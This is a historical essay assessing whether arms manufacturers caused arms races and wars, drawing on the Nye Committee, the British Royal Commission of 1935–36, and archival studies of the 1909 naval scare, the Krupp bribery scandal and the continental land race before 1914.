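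The War, Navy and Commerce Departments, and even the State Department, often helped arms companies to sell abroad, according to the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936). The War Department encouraged exports of modern equipment to keep the makers in business until the next war. A General Ruggles reportedly thought it "vastly more important" to keep du Pont making propellants than to keep its production methods secret.

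American naval missions in Brazil and Peru also helped American arms makers and took a leading part in war games directed at "a potential enemy". This makes it harder to say what the companies added. A Peruvian minister who bought submarines might have been responding to Electric Boat's agent, to the naval mission, or to the Chilean fleet.

### Loans, arms sales and the American entry into war in 1917

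Many Americans most wanted the committee to investigate the claim that profits had drawn the United States into the First World War. After 1914, Britain and France bought enormous quantities of American weapons, food and raw materials, much of it on credit. According to the figures usually quoted, by early 1917 American lenders had advanced $2.3 billion to Britain and its allies but only $27 million to Germany. If the Allies lost, the lenders might not recover their money and the exporters would lose their best customers, so both had a reason to want the United States to rescue the Allies.

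The committee devoted more than 2,000 printed pages of hearings to Morgan and the Allied loans. According to the Boston Public Library, it held that opportunities for profit, "shared by many more than big businessmen", had made it harder to keep the country out of the war. It did not conclude that bankers and munitions makers were solely responsible for American entry. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center similarly says the committee found ample evidence that the industry had profited handsomely but little support for the theory that it had conspired to draw the nation into war.

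The ratio of 85 to 1 in loans doesn't show that the lenders had any influence over Wilson, because it reflects which side could trade with the United States. Britain's navy controlled the Atlantic, so Germany could carry few American goods home and had little reason to borrow dollars to buy them.

The timing also counts against the theory. Lending grew through 1915 and 1916 while the United States stayed neutral. In November 1916 the Federal Reserve Board, with Wilson's approval, warned American banks against buying the Allies' short-term treasury bills. The warning made it harder for Britain to finance its purchases, so Wilson would have been unlikely to support it if he was protecting the lenders.

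Historians usually attribute American entry into the war to Germany's actions in early 1917 instead. From 1 February, German submarines began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Wilson broke off relations two days later. In March, American newspapers published the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Submarines sank several American ships that month, and Congress declared war on 6 April. The loans had created an interest in an Allied victory long before then, but it was the submarine campaign that changed Wilson's policy.

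A weaker form of the economic explanation survives this objection. Germany wanted to starve Britain of supplies, many of which came from the United States on credit. With less of this trade, Germany would have had less to gain from sinking American ships and might not have risked war. In that sense the trade helped cause American entry into the war, even if no banker or arms maker influenced Wilson.

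But much of the trade was in food, cotton and other ordinary goods, and farmers and factory workers profited from it too. A ban on arms exports alone would have left Germany with a reason to attack the food ships. So even the weaker form is more an argument about neutral trade in wartime than about arms makers.

### How much the letters prove

The committee acknowledged that its evidence did not show that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers and their agents". The senators added that wars rarely have a single cause, and that it was dangerous to leave companies free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". This is the contributing-cause version of the thesis, and the letters support parts of it. They show that companies bribed officials, supplied rivals and hoped that one sale would provoke another.

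The papers are much weaker evidence of how many extra weapons these efforts sold. A salesman writing to head office wants credit for an order, and may attribute it to his own cunning when the navy had already decided to buy. The committee's selection of documents made this worse. A letter reporting that a ministry had ordered six guns under a plan it drew up the year before would have been valuable evidence, but anyone hunting for scandal would have had little reason to print it. Spear's and Carse's letters are more convincing than most because neither man was taking credit for a sale.

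The committee's reputation has since changed a good deal. Harry Truman, who led the Senate's investigation of military contracts during the Second World War, dismissed it as "pure demagoguery". Wiltz's *In Search of Peace* (1963) is a book-length history of the inquiry. Coulter's *The Senate Munitions Inquiry of the 1930s* (1997) argued that the inquiry "did not belong to Senator Nye". The Journal of American History's reviewer agreed with Coulter that the committee was, with occasional lapses, more sophisticated than any simple merchants-of-death theory.

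More recently the business historian David Shorten, in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924*, argued that the committee was mainly concerned with the munitions industry's part in fuelling South American wars and rearming Germany, rather than with 1917. The committee also had the companies' recent letters on these subjects, whereas its case about 1917 depended on inferring a president's motives from a bank's accounts.

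Even so, the letters give the most detail about countries that imported most of their weapons, where one agent might deal directly with the minister and a few submarines could change the military balance. Britain and Germany had large arms industries, naval staffs and intelligence services of their own, so an agent's warning would have competed with more advice from other sources. The senators acknowledged this, writing that there was "less important dynamite loose" in South America and China than in western Europe. They left the investigation of the European companies, and of the claim that Skoda had financed Hitler, to commissions with full powers in the countries concerned.

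## The British Royal Commission on private arms manufacture, 1935–36

Britain appointed its own commission a year before the Nye Committee reported, but the commissioners made little use of company papers. They spent most of their time hearing witnesses argue over whether the state should take over the industry.

Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald announced the commission's members on 18 February 1935, according to Hansard (1935), the parliamentary record. A royal commission is a panel that studies a question and recommends a policy, which ministers can ignore. The Labour opposition had called for an end to private manufacture in November 1934, and the Nye hearings had just embarrassed Vickers in the British newspapers. Meanwhile, the League of Nations Union, a large peace organisation, was canvassing the country for its Peace Ballot. One question asked whether an international agreement should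 prohibit making and selling arms for private profit. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a recent history of the country's naval and air lobbies, 90 per cent of participants answered yes.

Sir John Bankes, a retired appeal judge, chaired the commission. The other members included Dame Rachel Crowdy, who had worked for the League of Nations, and Sir Philip Gibbs, a former war correspondent who became the toughest questioner. The National Archives' *Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms* reproduces the terms of reference. The members had to judge whether Britain, alone or with other countries, could and should replace private manufacture with a state monopoly. They also had to suggest ways of reducing the "kinds of objections" mentioned in Article 8 of the League Covenant and review Britain's controls on arms exports. They were not required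 to find out whether arms firms had caused an arms race or a war.

### Powers the commission did not use

The commission held 22 public sessions in 1935 and 1936. Time's *Munitions Among Gentlemen* contrasted their "decorum and courtesy" with the hostile questioning in Washington. A more important difference was that Nye's staff had subpoenaed the companies' files.

It is less clear whether the British members could have done the same. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial*, a campaign group's history of the commission, states that the commission had no power to subpoena witnesses or put them on oath. But Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, told the Commons that it had "certain powers to subpoena witnesses" (Hansard, 1937). Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP who had given evidence against the firms, replied that the commission had never used them. The commissioners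 wrote that, given their terms of reference, they had not investigated the alleged evils in detail, either in Britain or abroad.

The one exception was Vickers-Armstrongs, which allowed two members of the commission to look through its files. They found a plan, which Noel-Baker dated to 1930 or 1931, to bribe the head of a foreign state with £50,000. Nobody paid the bribe, but the commission concluded that two firms had connived at their joint agent's offer until they began to doubt where the money would end up, and it censured both.

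Noel-Baker said that the two members had spent only a few hours on files they had picked almost at random. If so, the discovery suggests that bribery was fairly common, because a short random search would probably miss a rare event. But he was arguing that the search was inadequate, and may have exaggerated how casual it was. The commission did not open another firm's files to see whether the case was typical.

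### The case against the firms

More than fifty organisations, with over two million members between them, sent submissions in favour of a ban, according to Arming All Sides. The commission chose a few witnesses to put the case in person.

David Lloyd George, Minister of Munitions and then Prime Minister during the First World War, made the most direct claim about an arms race. He testified that during the naval scare before the war, arms firms told a Cabinet committee they had secret information that Germany was laying down more ships than its published programme allowed. The information was "completely inaccurate", according to the cabled report *Lloyd George's Allegations*, but he had no doubt that it influenced the Cabinet.

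This is the kind of evidence needed for the counterfactual test, since it links a firm's report to a government's decision. But Lloyd George was recalling events from more than 25 years earlier, and as Chancellor he had opposed the larger building programme. He also described a "great agitation for big ships" at the time, so the Cabinet may have been moving towards a larger order anyway.

Christopher Addison, another former Minister of Munitions, wanted a single state manufacturer, mainly for the sake of efficiency. He said private firms had failed to make enough munitions until the government took control of production in 1915. If he was right, that was a good reason for public ownership, but a more efficient state factory could supply an arms race just as well as Vickers could.

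The Union of Democratic Control, which had campaigned against secret diplomacy since 1914, sent Sir William Jowitt to explain the gaps in export licensing. Firms needed a government licence to sell controlled products abroad. Jowitt complained that aircraft and the raw chemicals for explosives were exempt, so a firm could export a "commercial" aeroplane and the buyer could fit guns to it afterwards. Another Union witness, the aircraft researcher McKinnon Wood, was convinced that manufacturers sold their designs to foreign governments.

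Harry Pollitt, the Communist leader, named people he linked to arms firms, including Bankes. His party also used League of Nations figures for 1928–32 to tell the commission that Britain was the world's largest arms exporter. Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, answered that Britain had only 11.1 per cent of the trade in 1934, well behind France and Czechoslovakia. Edgerton (2008) examined the dispute in *The British military-industrial complex in history* and concluded that "the communists were right". Hankey had counted only exports outside the empire and had chosen a favourable year. By the same method, Britain was the largest exporter in 1929, 1930 and 1931, with between 19 and 28.1 per cent. The League's figures also left out warships and military aircraft, which were important British exports.

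Pollitt's figures showed that British firms had many opportunities to fuel other countries' rivalries, but not how many of the buyers were in an arms race. Edgerton also notes that most of the campaigners' evidence came from before 1914. This weakened their case for changing the industry as it was in 1935.

### Vickers, ICI and Soley

Vickers's chairman, Sir Herbert Lawrence, testified for the company, as did Sir Charles Craven, the managing director to whom Electric Boat had complained about the peace between Chile and Peru. They argued that the company made most of its profit in peacetime and that its main customer, the British government, kept it under control. Craven said that Vickers products were no more dangerous than any others, and that he had never been hurt by a gun but had nearly lost an eye to a Christmas cracker.

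The commission also questioned Craven about letters with phrases such as "Geneva or some other fancy Covenant", and about one that discussed what would happen if Geneva "upsets large submarines". He replied that he did not accept that arms firms created wars, and that the business was "not a very profitable" one, according to the Manawatu Times' *Not Very Profitable* (1936). The letters show his hostility to arms limitation, as the Nye letters had shown that of his American partners. Low average profits would not have removed the motive, since a company with idle slipways has more reason to want another submarine order.

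The chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Sir Harry McGowan, was franker. Gibbs asked him about supplying Japan for its invasion of Manchuria while supplying China to defend the province. McGowan said he had "no objection to selling to both sides", and added, "I am not a purist in these things." He argued that the customers would otherwise build their own plants. *British Trade in Arms*, a cabled report of the hearing, says he defended an agreement that let an Italian firm make cartridges on the grounds that somebody else would have provided the help. Gibbs told him this was "not a very good answer".

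McGowan's first argument was better than his second. A country that builds its own munitions plant may end up with more capacity than one that imports, so refusing an order might not have reduced the buyer's arms for long. That was plausible for Japan, which was already industrialised, but less so for a poor country in the middle of a war. He gave no evidence about what either customer would have done.

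ICI had less to gain from an arms race than McGowan's remark might suggest. *Trade in Arms*, a fuller newspaper account of his evidence, reports that military products had made up 1.8 per cent of the company's turnover over the previous five years, and foreign military sales 0.9 per cent. In the explosives and metals divisions, which made the munitions, the military share was 5.6 per cent. An agent paid to sell cartridges might still have welcomed a war scare, even if it hardly affected the company's accounts. McGowan's testimony shows that ICI was willing to sell to both sides, but it doesn't show that ICI's sales made either side buy more.

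Captain John Ball of the Soley Armament Company dealt in second-hand weapons and reportedly said he controlled so many that selling them in bulk could change the political position in some parts of the world. He denied causing wars and claimed only to anticipate them intelligently. The British government had helped to create this trade by choosing Soley as the only dealer for its surplus small arms. It had also refused some of the firm's applications for export licences, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Arms Inquiry* (1936).

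The company witnesses did little to help their case. J. A. Spender, one of the commissioners, later wrote that he had taken "a much lighter view" of the scandals until he heard the companies' defence.

### Hankey's argument for reserve capacity

Hankey gave the most influential evidence for the firms in May 1936. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told MPs that Hankey had suggested appearing himself and spoke in a personal capacity, but that his evidence broadly represented the views of officials in six departments (Hansard, 1936). The Nelson Evening Mail's *Arms Commission* (1936) reported Hankey's testimony the next day, so *Arming All Sides* can't be entirely right that the departments gave evidence in strict privacy.

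Hankey's central argument rested on a bargain like the one Fortune had described, in which private firms maintain reserve capacity for a war so that the government need not pay for it. Both civil work and foreign orders could support this capacity. He therefore believed that abolishing private arms manufacture would be disastrous for imperial defence.

ICI's civil work gave it reserve capacity for making arms. Its fertiliser plant could switch to ingredients for explosives, and its nitroglycerine plant, which supplied mines and quarries, could help to make cordite for guns. Vickers had much less civil work, so its reserve capacity depended more on foreign orders. According to figures the companies gave the commission, arms made up 68.9 per cent of Vickers-Armstrongs' business and 98 per cent of Vickers Aviation's. Vickers witnesses described an anti-aircraft gun that had won foreign contracts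 worth hundreds of thousands of pounds, although the British government had bought none. Britain could still order the gun if it needed it, which was the benefit Hankey had in mind.

Hankey also defended exports to countries that later became enemies. Turkish troops had fired British-made weapons at British soldiers in the Dardanelles in 1915. Hankey told the commission that having supplied an enemy's weapons was an advantage, because the supplier would understand them. Noel-Baker answered in the Commons that the soldiers under fire had gained nothing from this.

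Addison gave the critics their best reply on reserve capacity. He maintained that the private reserve that existed in 1914 had failed to produce enough until the state took charge. Hankey could answer that the state had needed private plant and workers to build on. They disagreed partly about who should own the reserve and partly about who should organise it. McGowan wanted private ownership but proposed a supervisory body with full powers, a sort of "shadow Ministry of Munitions".

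Hankey's export figures also fit poorly with his argument, because the smaller the export trade was, the less capacity it could have sustained. If Edgerton's correction is right, exports may have done more for British defence than Hankey's figures implied, but British firms were also supplying more arms for rivalries between other countries. The reserve-capacity argument was a reason for Britain to keep its private firms, but it did not rebut the charge that their exports fed arms races abroad.

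### The verdict of October 1936

In its unanimous report, published in October 1936, the commission rejected a state monopoly. It judged that abolishing private manufacture in Britain alone "may be practicable; but it is undesirable", and could not recommend a general system of state monopolies under existing conditions. According to an early summary in the Auckland Star, *Arms Inquiry* (1936), the members feared that a state monopoly would need a special reserve of labour and would draw arms into party politics.

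*Arming All Sides* attributes this decision to Hankey's influence. He may well have contributed to it, but people on the other side had similar doubts before he testified. According to the University of Warwick's *The Arms Trade*, an internal memorandum for the Trades Union Congress argued in June 1935 that a state takeover would be economically and politically impractical.

The commissioners also went through the accusations on the League's 1921 list and gave a finding on each:

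| Accusation against the firms | Finding |
|---|---|
| Stirring up war scares and pressing for more arms | Not persuaded that British firms had done this |
| Bribing officials | Did not believe that firms attempted it in Britain; censured two firms over the £50,000 offer abroad |
| Spreading false reports of rivals' programmes | One incident was the only evidence offered |
| Controlling newspapers | No evidence that supported the charge |
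| Forming rings and raising prices | Not established |

The incident in the third row involved H. H. Mulliner, an arms company director who had warned the government about German naval preparations before the 1909 scare.

These findings don't clear the firms of as much as they seem to. The commission was "not persuaded on the evidence given before us", but it hadn't searched for the evidence most likely to persuade it. Its finding on war scares was also about British firms pressing Britain to arm, whereas the most revealing letters in the Nye files were about sales to weaker countries. Noel-Baker complained that the commission had excluded all foreign evidence.

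The commission's members worried that arms firms were using patriotic societies such as the Air League to press for larger armaments. In the 1920s the aircraft maker Frederick Handley Page had offered the League £5,000 a year for two years, on condition that it gave a new secretary general, P. R. C. Groves, a free hand. He withdrew the offer after The Times reported it. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* warns against overstating such links, because the air and navy societies were often short of money and sometimes refused arms makers' subscriptions, including those of Vickers-Armstrongs. The offer shows how a firm might have paid a society to spread alarm, but not that Britain ordered more aircraft as a result.

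Even so, the commission wanted far more state control. It proposed that the government take full responsibility for arms production, with state factories able to make every type of weapon and a minister to organise supplies for all three services. It wanted to limit profits in peacetime, and to nationalise the industry and eliminate profits in wartime. On exports, it recommended tighter licensing and an end to private sales of surplus arms. Officers and civil servants would need a minister's consent before joining an arms firm. In *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry*, the historian Anderson writes that the report scolded the government for its lax control over arms sales abroad.

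None of these proposals depended on finding that the firms had caused an arms race. The commissioners saw "something revolting" in particular groups profiting from killing, and thought ministers should respect the public's strong feeling about it. They also had practical reasons for wanting better organisation before a war. They believed the most effective remedy would be an international agreement to limit arms, which would have restrained governments as well as their suppliers.

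### The government's response

The government took seven months to reply. According to Arming All Sides, which relies here on Anderson (1994), in *British rearmament and the "merchants of death"*, the Cabinet gave the report to Hankey, who was among the strongest opponents of a supply ministry. He drafted a response that left out the recommendations contrary to existing policy. The government published it almost unchanged as a White Paper, an official statement of policy, on 6 May 1937. (The campaign group also describes the defence White Paper of 1936 as following the commission's recommendations. It had in fact come out in March of that year, before the commission finished.)

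Ministers accepted the case against a state monopoly. They rejected a Ministry of Supply and judged the existing controls on profits adequate, according to the newspaper report *Partial Acceptance*. Their main concession was to stop issuing open general licences for military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances. These licences had allowed exports without a separate permit for each sale.

When the Commons debated the response on 26 May, Noel-Baker left out the general conclusions that ministers liked and calculated that the government had accepted 1 per cent of the proposals. Inskip treated those conclusions as the main questions and the rest as subsidiary. Griffith made the stronger argument, since the commission had rejected a monopoly partly because it was proposing stricter control instead.

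The debate also returned to whether arms firms caused wars. Noel-Baker said that a £50,000 bribe might have started an arms race in some countries, but this was speculation, since nobody had paid such a bribe. His stronger example was the Chaco War, which a League commission had found could not have continued without foreign arms. But Bolivia and Paraguay could have fought with weapons from foreign state arsenals, so the finding is evidence against the arms trade more than against private ownership. Inskip replied that every industry had scandals and that the Royal Commission had found no evidence of wider abuses because "there was no evidence to get". But the Royal Commission had searched the files of only one firm, so he could not have known that.

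Labour still promised to abolish private manufacture, as France was then beginning to do. The British government instead created a Ministry of Supply in 1939, as it enlarged the army after Germany occupied Prague. The commission had wanted a ministry for all three services, but the new one mainly supplied the army. It left Vickers and ICI in private hands.

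## Archives: arms firms and the European arms races before 1914

Much of what campaigners told the Royal Commission concerned the years before 1914, and the commissioners made little attempt to check it against company or government files. Historians have since read the Admiralty's intelligence papers, Krupp's archive and the records of the German trials. They can now say much about what the firm did in some of the most famous scandals, what the government already knew and whether it would have placed the order anyway.

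### Mulliner and the naval scare of 1909

In May 1906 Herbert Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the British Admiralty that Krupp was greatly enlarging its factory at Essen and installing machinery that could only be meant for heavy naval guns. He had an obvious motive, since Coventry had recently invested in a plant for big guns that stood idle while the orders went to Vickers and Armstrong, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*.

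Mulliner kept up his warnings for three years. By early 1909 the Admiralty was convinced that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts, the new big-gun battleships, ahead of its published timetable, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". On 3 March Prime Minister Herbert Asquith received Mulliner at Downing Street. About ten days later the government, which had ordered only two dreadnoughts the year before, announced four, with four more to follow if the fears about Germany proved justified. Parliament approved the additional four in July.

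Arming All Sides treats the episode as a scare invented by an arms maker. In December 1909 the Gisborne Times (1909) reported Mulliner's own claim that interviews with ministers had led the government to accept his conclusions. But he had lost his job by then and was complaining publicly about how the Admiralty had treated him, so he had good reason to exaggerate his importance.

In the Admiralty's papers, Mulliner plays a much smaller part. Seligmann (2010), in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, found that officials distrusted him from the start. The Controller of the Navy wrote on Mulliner's 1906 letter that "a confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty had known since 1905 that Krupp was expanding, probably because its naval attaché in Berlin had toured the works that summer. The attaché's successor, Commander Philip Dumas,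 visited Essen in 1906 and 1907 and saw the new workshops. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the Director of Naval Intelligence noted that he merely confirmed what others had been reporting.

The timing also counts against Mulliner's version. After two years of his warnings, the government still ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. It was reports from the next attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, that alarmed the Admiralty. From October 1908 he wrote that German yards already had battleship contracts that they weren't due to receive until April 1909. On 15 January 1909, nearly seven weeks before Mulliner went to Downing Street, the Sea Lords (the admirals who helped run the navy) signed a statement vouching for the acceleration. They also let it be known that they would resign if the Cabinet ignored them.

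Heath was right about the contracts. In late March Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who headed the German navy office, admitted to the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he had promised contracts for two ships to the private yards Schichau and Blohm & Voss the previous autumn. He said he did it to get a better price. Lloyd George was therefore too harsh when he told the Royal Commission that the information about German building had been "completely inaccurate". But the Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. It feared that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, or even 21, by the spring of 1912, when Germany in fact had ten.

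Arms firms remain implicated even though Mulliner is cleared, because the Admiralty turned to Vickers to check Heath's reports. Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at Vickers, travelled to Germany in late February 1909. When Schichau refused to let him into its Danzig yard, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year. A senior Admiralty official later recalled Dawson and Heath as the two most important sources in the scare.

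Vickers stood to gain from extra dreadnoughts at least as much as Coventry did. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval background, but that background is better evidence that he could observe accurately than that he was independent. Heinrich Ehrhardt's firm, Krupp's main German competitor, also contributed to the alarm. One of its representatives told a British military attaché in Constantinople that Krupp was equipping itself to secretly build a fleet equal to Britain's.

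How many ships did the firms add? Dawson's reports came after the attaché had raised the alarm, and there is no sign that he made anything up. The Admiralty would have pressed for a large programme without him. If the firms made a difference to the number, it was probably somewhere between the six dreadnoughts that the Admiralty first wanted and the eight it got, and the Conservative opposition was pushing the same way. (Its leader, Arthur Balfour, was an important shareholder in Coventry, according to Arming All Sides, though a party that campaigned on naval strength hardly needed that reason.)

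Commercial interests fed the scare in another way, without anyone trying to spread alarm. Tirpitz said that Schichau had begun work early to avoid dismissing workers. Dumas later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the Admiralty and the Foreign Office much the same thing, that the Germans were starting ships early "almost wholly for business purposes". The First Sea Lord, Sir John Fisher, repeated the point in a letter ten days after Dumas saw him. So a shipyard short of work and a navy office looking for a bargain produced the signs that frightened Britain. A state dockyard with idle workers might have done the same. The British admirals planned for the worst case even though they had heard the harmless explanation.

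Mulliner's company gained little at first. In July 1909 an MP complained that Coventry had received no orders for heavy gun mountings and that its plant was idle. The First Lord of the Admiralty replied only that he had placed a trial order for guns (Hansard (1909)). Large orders followed after a rear admiral replaced Mulliner.

The scare may have done more lasting harm to diplomacy. When Winston Churchill proposed a year's pause in naval building in 1912, Tirpitz reportedly dismissed it as another dishonest British manoeuvre, "like the Mulliner scare". He had plenty of other reasons to refuse, but the quotation, if accurate, is slight evidence that the false alarm made the rivalry harder to settle.

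### Krupp's informants in the Prussian army

In November 1912 Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democratic member of the Reichstag, received an anonymous package containing 17 confidential reports on army contracts. He passed them to the war minister. The police intercepted Krupp's post, and in February 1913 they arrested a Krupp employee, Maximilian Brandt, along with several members of the military administration. The police also searched the company's headquarters and seized 741 such reports from the previous three years. Liebknecht made the affair public in April, while the Reichstag was debating the military budget.

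Bösch (2005), in *Krupps „Kornwalzer“*, used the company's archive and the trial records to reconstruct what Brandt had done. Krupp sent him to its Berlin office in 1906, when Ehrhardt's company was breaking into a business that Krupp had nearly monopolised. Brandt had once worked for the army's artillery testing commission, and he took his old comrades out for beer, bowling and the theatre. He gave them ten or twenty marks for an interesting piece of news and up to about 100 marks at Christmas. In return they copied out competitors' prices for him and told him about rival designs, test results and the army's future needs, including what it would have to buy if it mobilised.

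The Spectator (1913) reported that the war minister had told the Reichstag the bribes went only to some corporals and a civil servant. A military court sentenced seven men to terms ranging from three weeks' arrest to six months in prison. In a second trial, the court gave Brandt four months and fined one Krupp director 1,200 marks. The scandal helped end the war minister's career, and the Reichstag passed a resolution that state factories should make the army's equipment where possible. The government set up an inquiry into arms supplies but gave it no power to question witnesses. That summer the Kaiser decorated Gustav Krupp, and in October Tirpitz assured him that "Krupp and the navy belong together historically".

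This was corruption, but it has little to do with an arms race. Brandt found out what the army planned to buy and what Krupp's competitors were offering. Krupp won one order for axles, for example, by slightly undercutting Ehrhardt. The company's lawyers argued that this had saved the state money, and that the contracts in question amounted to only 0.15 per cent of its turnover. Bösch rejects both points as a measure of the harm, since properly secret bids would have saved more, and advance knowledge of the army's plans was worth more than any one contract. But nothing in the evidence he describes suggests that Brandt urged the officers to increase their orders.

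The scandal was also a rough test of the thesis. Liebknecht had timed his speech to hurt the government's plans for higher military spending, and for months newspapers reported extensively on Krupp, Germany's largest arms maker, bribing soldiers. The Reichstag passed the army law of 1913 anyway. If support for rearmament had depended on Krupp's influence, one would expect some of it to fall away once the company was in disgrace.

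### A false report for Le Figaro

In the same weeks the socialist press reprinted an old letter from another German company, the Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken, which made machine guns. According to The Spectator, the letter gave instructions for placing an announcement in a widely read French newspaper (usually identified as Le Figaro) that the French government intended to double its machine guns. The company hoped the German government would order more in response.

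In this case, a company set out to invent a foreign threat to its own country to sell weapons. No other case from before 1914 fits the merchants-of-death charge so exactly. Mulliner may well have believed his warnings, and Brandt was trying to learn what the army wanted rather than to change it.

But the letter proves only that the company tried to plant a false story. Some newspapers reported that a French paper had printed it, while The Spectator mentioned only the instructions. Even if it was printed, showing that it affected German purchases would require a German order that grew afterwards and some sign that the officials who placed it had the French figure in mind. A general staff with its own attaché in Paris could have checked such a story fairly easily, though members of the Reichstag, who had to vote the money, would have been easier to fool.

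The sales at stake were also small. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, notes that European armies adopted machine guns as standard equipment after 1905, but only in small numbers, and that such new weapons contributed little to the rise in military spending. The German army was going to buy machine guns whatever Le Figaro printed, so the company could at most have persuaded it to buy more of them or to buy them sooner.

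### The armour-plate ring

The best-known international ring, the Harvey United Steel Company, sold armour for warships. According to Arming All Sides' *Brothers in Arms?*, Vickers joined in 1901, and until 1913 the trust brought together the chief arms firms of Britain, Germany, France, Italy and the United States. It was named after the Harvey process, a patented way of hardening the face of a steel plate.

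The evidence is thin because the site took its account from *The Secret International*, the pamphlet that had presented the League's list of accusations as findings. Campaigners objected that firms in rival countries were sharing in the profits of a race between their own governments. That was a fair complaint about patriotism, but price-fixing on its own would have tended to slow the race.

German armour makers slowed the race by delivering late. Krupp and the Dillingen works produced almost all the navy's armour, and Seligmann found that the navy office could do almost nothing to make them deliver on time. The plates rarely arrived on schedule, which held up the ships. Tirpitz wanted his battleships sooner, but German yards still took 36 to 40 months to finish one. The British admirals seem to have known little about this bottleneck. If they had understood it, they would have had less reason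 to fear 21 German dreadnoughts by 1912.

Market power could also feed a race indirectly. A government that breaks up a duopoly may get cheaper guns, but it also gets another seller with a reason to spread alarm. Mulliner's company, Coventry, is an example. From 1902 Vickers and Armstrong shared their designs for British work. The Admiralty and the War Office wanted a check on the two firms and encouraged the founding of Coventry. Vickers and Armstrong then reportedly cut their prices to keep it out. This left Coventry with expensive new machinery and few orders, and Mulliner, its managing director, wrote letters about Krupp.

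Abroad, Vickers and Armstrong cooperated more and more closely. In her *Bibliography* for a study of the two firms, Spear (2023) lists an archival document recording their agreement of 31 December 1913 to develop their naval and military business in the Balkan states. The agreement's title shows that the companies meant to develop this business together, but not that they gave the Balkan governments a reason to buy.

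The business historian Clive Trebilcock, who wrote the standard history of Vickers before 1914, thought that much of what people believed about the British arms makers was legend. He dated the boom in their business from the Naval Defence Act of 1889. Arming All Sides quotes his view that the Act set off "an immense bout of warlike expenditure" on the continent. Echevarria (2015), in *Strategy and Arms Races*, dates the naval race from the same Act. Britain meant it to discourage competitors by setting a standard too high for them to reach, but France and Russia responded by spending more.

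Vickers began dealing in arms only in 1888. By 1914 it was nearly the size of Armstrong, so most of its growth came after the race had begun. This is consistent with governments starting the race and the firms growing rich from it. Trebilcock recognised that the arms market was peculiar because production "merely calls forth more production", but that effect depends on governments reacting to each other's purchases.

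### Industry and the German fleet

The strongest academic case for industrial influence concerns Germany. In 1930 the historian Eckart Kehr argued that the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 came out of a domestic bargain in which heavy industry got warship orders, Prussian landowners got higher tariffs on imported grain, and both groups hoped to keep the Social Democrats from power. Volker Berghahn developed this explanation in 1971. He argued that Tirpitz designed the laws so that the yards would build a set number of ships each year with little interference from the Reichstag, and so that the fleet would rally the middle classes behind the monarchy.

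Steady warship building was good for Krupp. But the coalition Kehr described was much broader than the arms makers, and its landowners wanted higher grain prices rather than battleships. In Berghahn's account, the plan was Tirpitz's, and he wanted support from industry among other groups. Both accounts could be true even if no company deceived the government about its needs. They suggest that a fleet could grow for reasons that had little to do with British strength, so the German naval laws don't fit well with a model in which countries arm only in response to their rivals.

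Echevarria gives more weight to Tirpitz's aims abroad. Tirpitz hoped that a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's would make war too risky for Britain and force it to share power overseas. The two explanations are compatible, since Tirpitz could have wanted a fleet to impress both the British and the voters. But if he would have wanted it for its effect on the British alone, industry's support affected how easily he got the money more than whether he asked for it.

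Michael Epkenhans, who has studied Krupp's relations with the navy most closely, found that the company's prices were in line with international levels despite its high profits, as Bösch notes. This weakens the old accusation that Krupp used the Kaiser's friendship to overcharge. Tirpitz's warm letter of 1913 is less informative than it looks, because he wrote it when both men wanted to deny the Social Democrats a victory. The late armour shows that Krupp could delay ships Tirpitz had already ordered, but not that it had any say in how many he ordered.

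The German government's decision in the winter of 1911–12 to give the army priority over new dreadnoughts is better evidence. The government was disappointed with what the navy had done for it in the recent crisis over Morocco. Stevenson notes that Krupp earned higher profits from naval guns than from army guns, so if the company had been directing German policy, it would probably have favored the navy.

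### The land race of 1910–14

The race between the continental armies is the hardest to explain with the merchants-of-death thesis. Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, and Stevenson attributes the increase mainly to the armies. But the governments were competing mostly for trained men. Equipment probably took less than a quarter of the continental armies' budgets, and state arsenals made some of it. When France decided to keep its conscripts for three years instead of two, arms makers gained little directly, and employers lost young workers to the army.

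The order of events also suggests that governments drove the arms race, since at each step a government could cite a new foreign danger or a rival's law. In 1910 Russia, recovering from its defeat by Japan, reorganised its army so that it could mobilise faster. The second Moroccan crisis of 1911 led to Germany's army law of 1912. The First Balkan War then strengthened Serbia on Austria-Hungary's border, and Germany passed another army law in 1913. France responded with its three-year service law and a large credit for equipment, and Russia with a four-year programme of expansion that its parliament finally approved in July 1914.

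Stevenson looked at confidential files as well as parliamentary debates, because a government might cite a foreign danger in public while responding to industrial pressure in private. He found ministers and generals who wanted to deter an attack, do better in the next crisis and improve their chances if war came. He judged that business lobbyists were too weak to force up military production targets on their own.

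The Defence League, a noisy German lobby founded in 1912, grew to 360,000 affiliated members. Arms makers had reason to welcome its campaign. But even the 1913 law gave the League less than it asked for, and Stevenson thinks such movements grew mainly because the diplomatic crises had inflamed nationalism. The German war ministry itself had earlier resisted a bigger army because it feared that less reliable recruits would be less useful against unrest at home. Arms firms could have done little about this objection, which had nothing to do with weapons.

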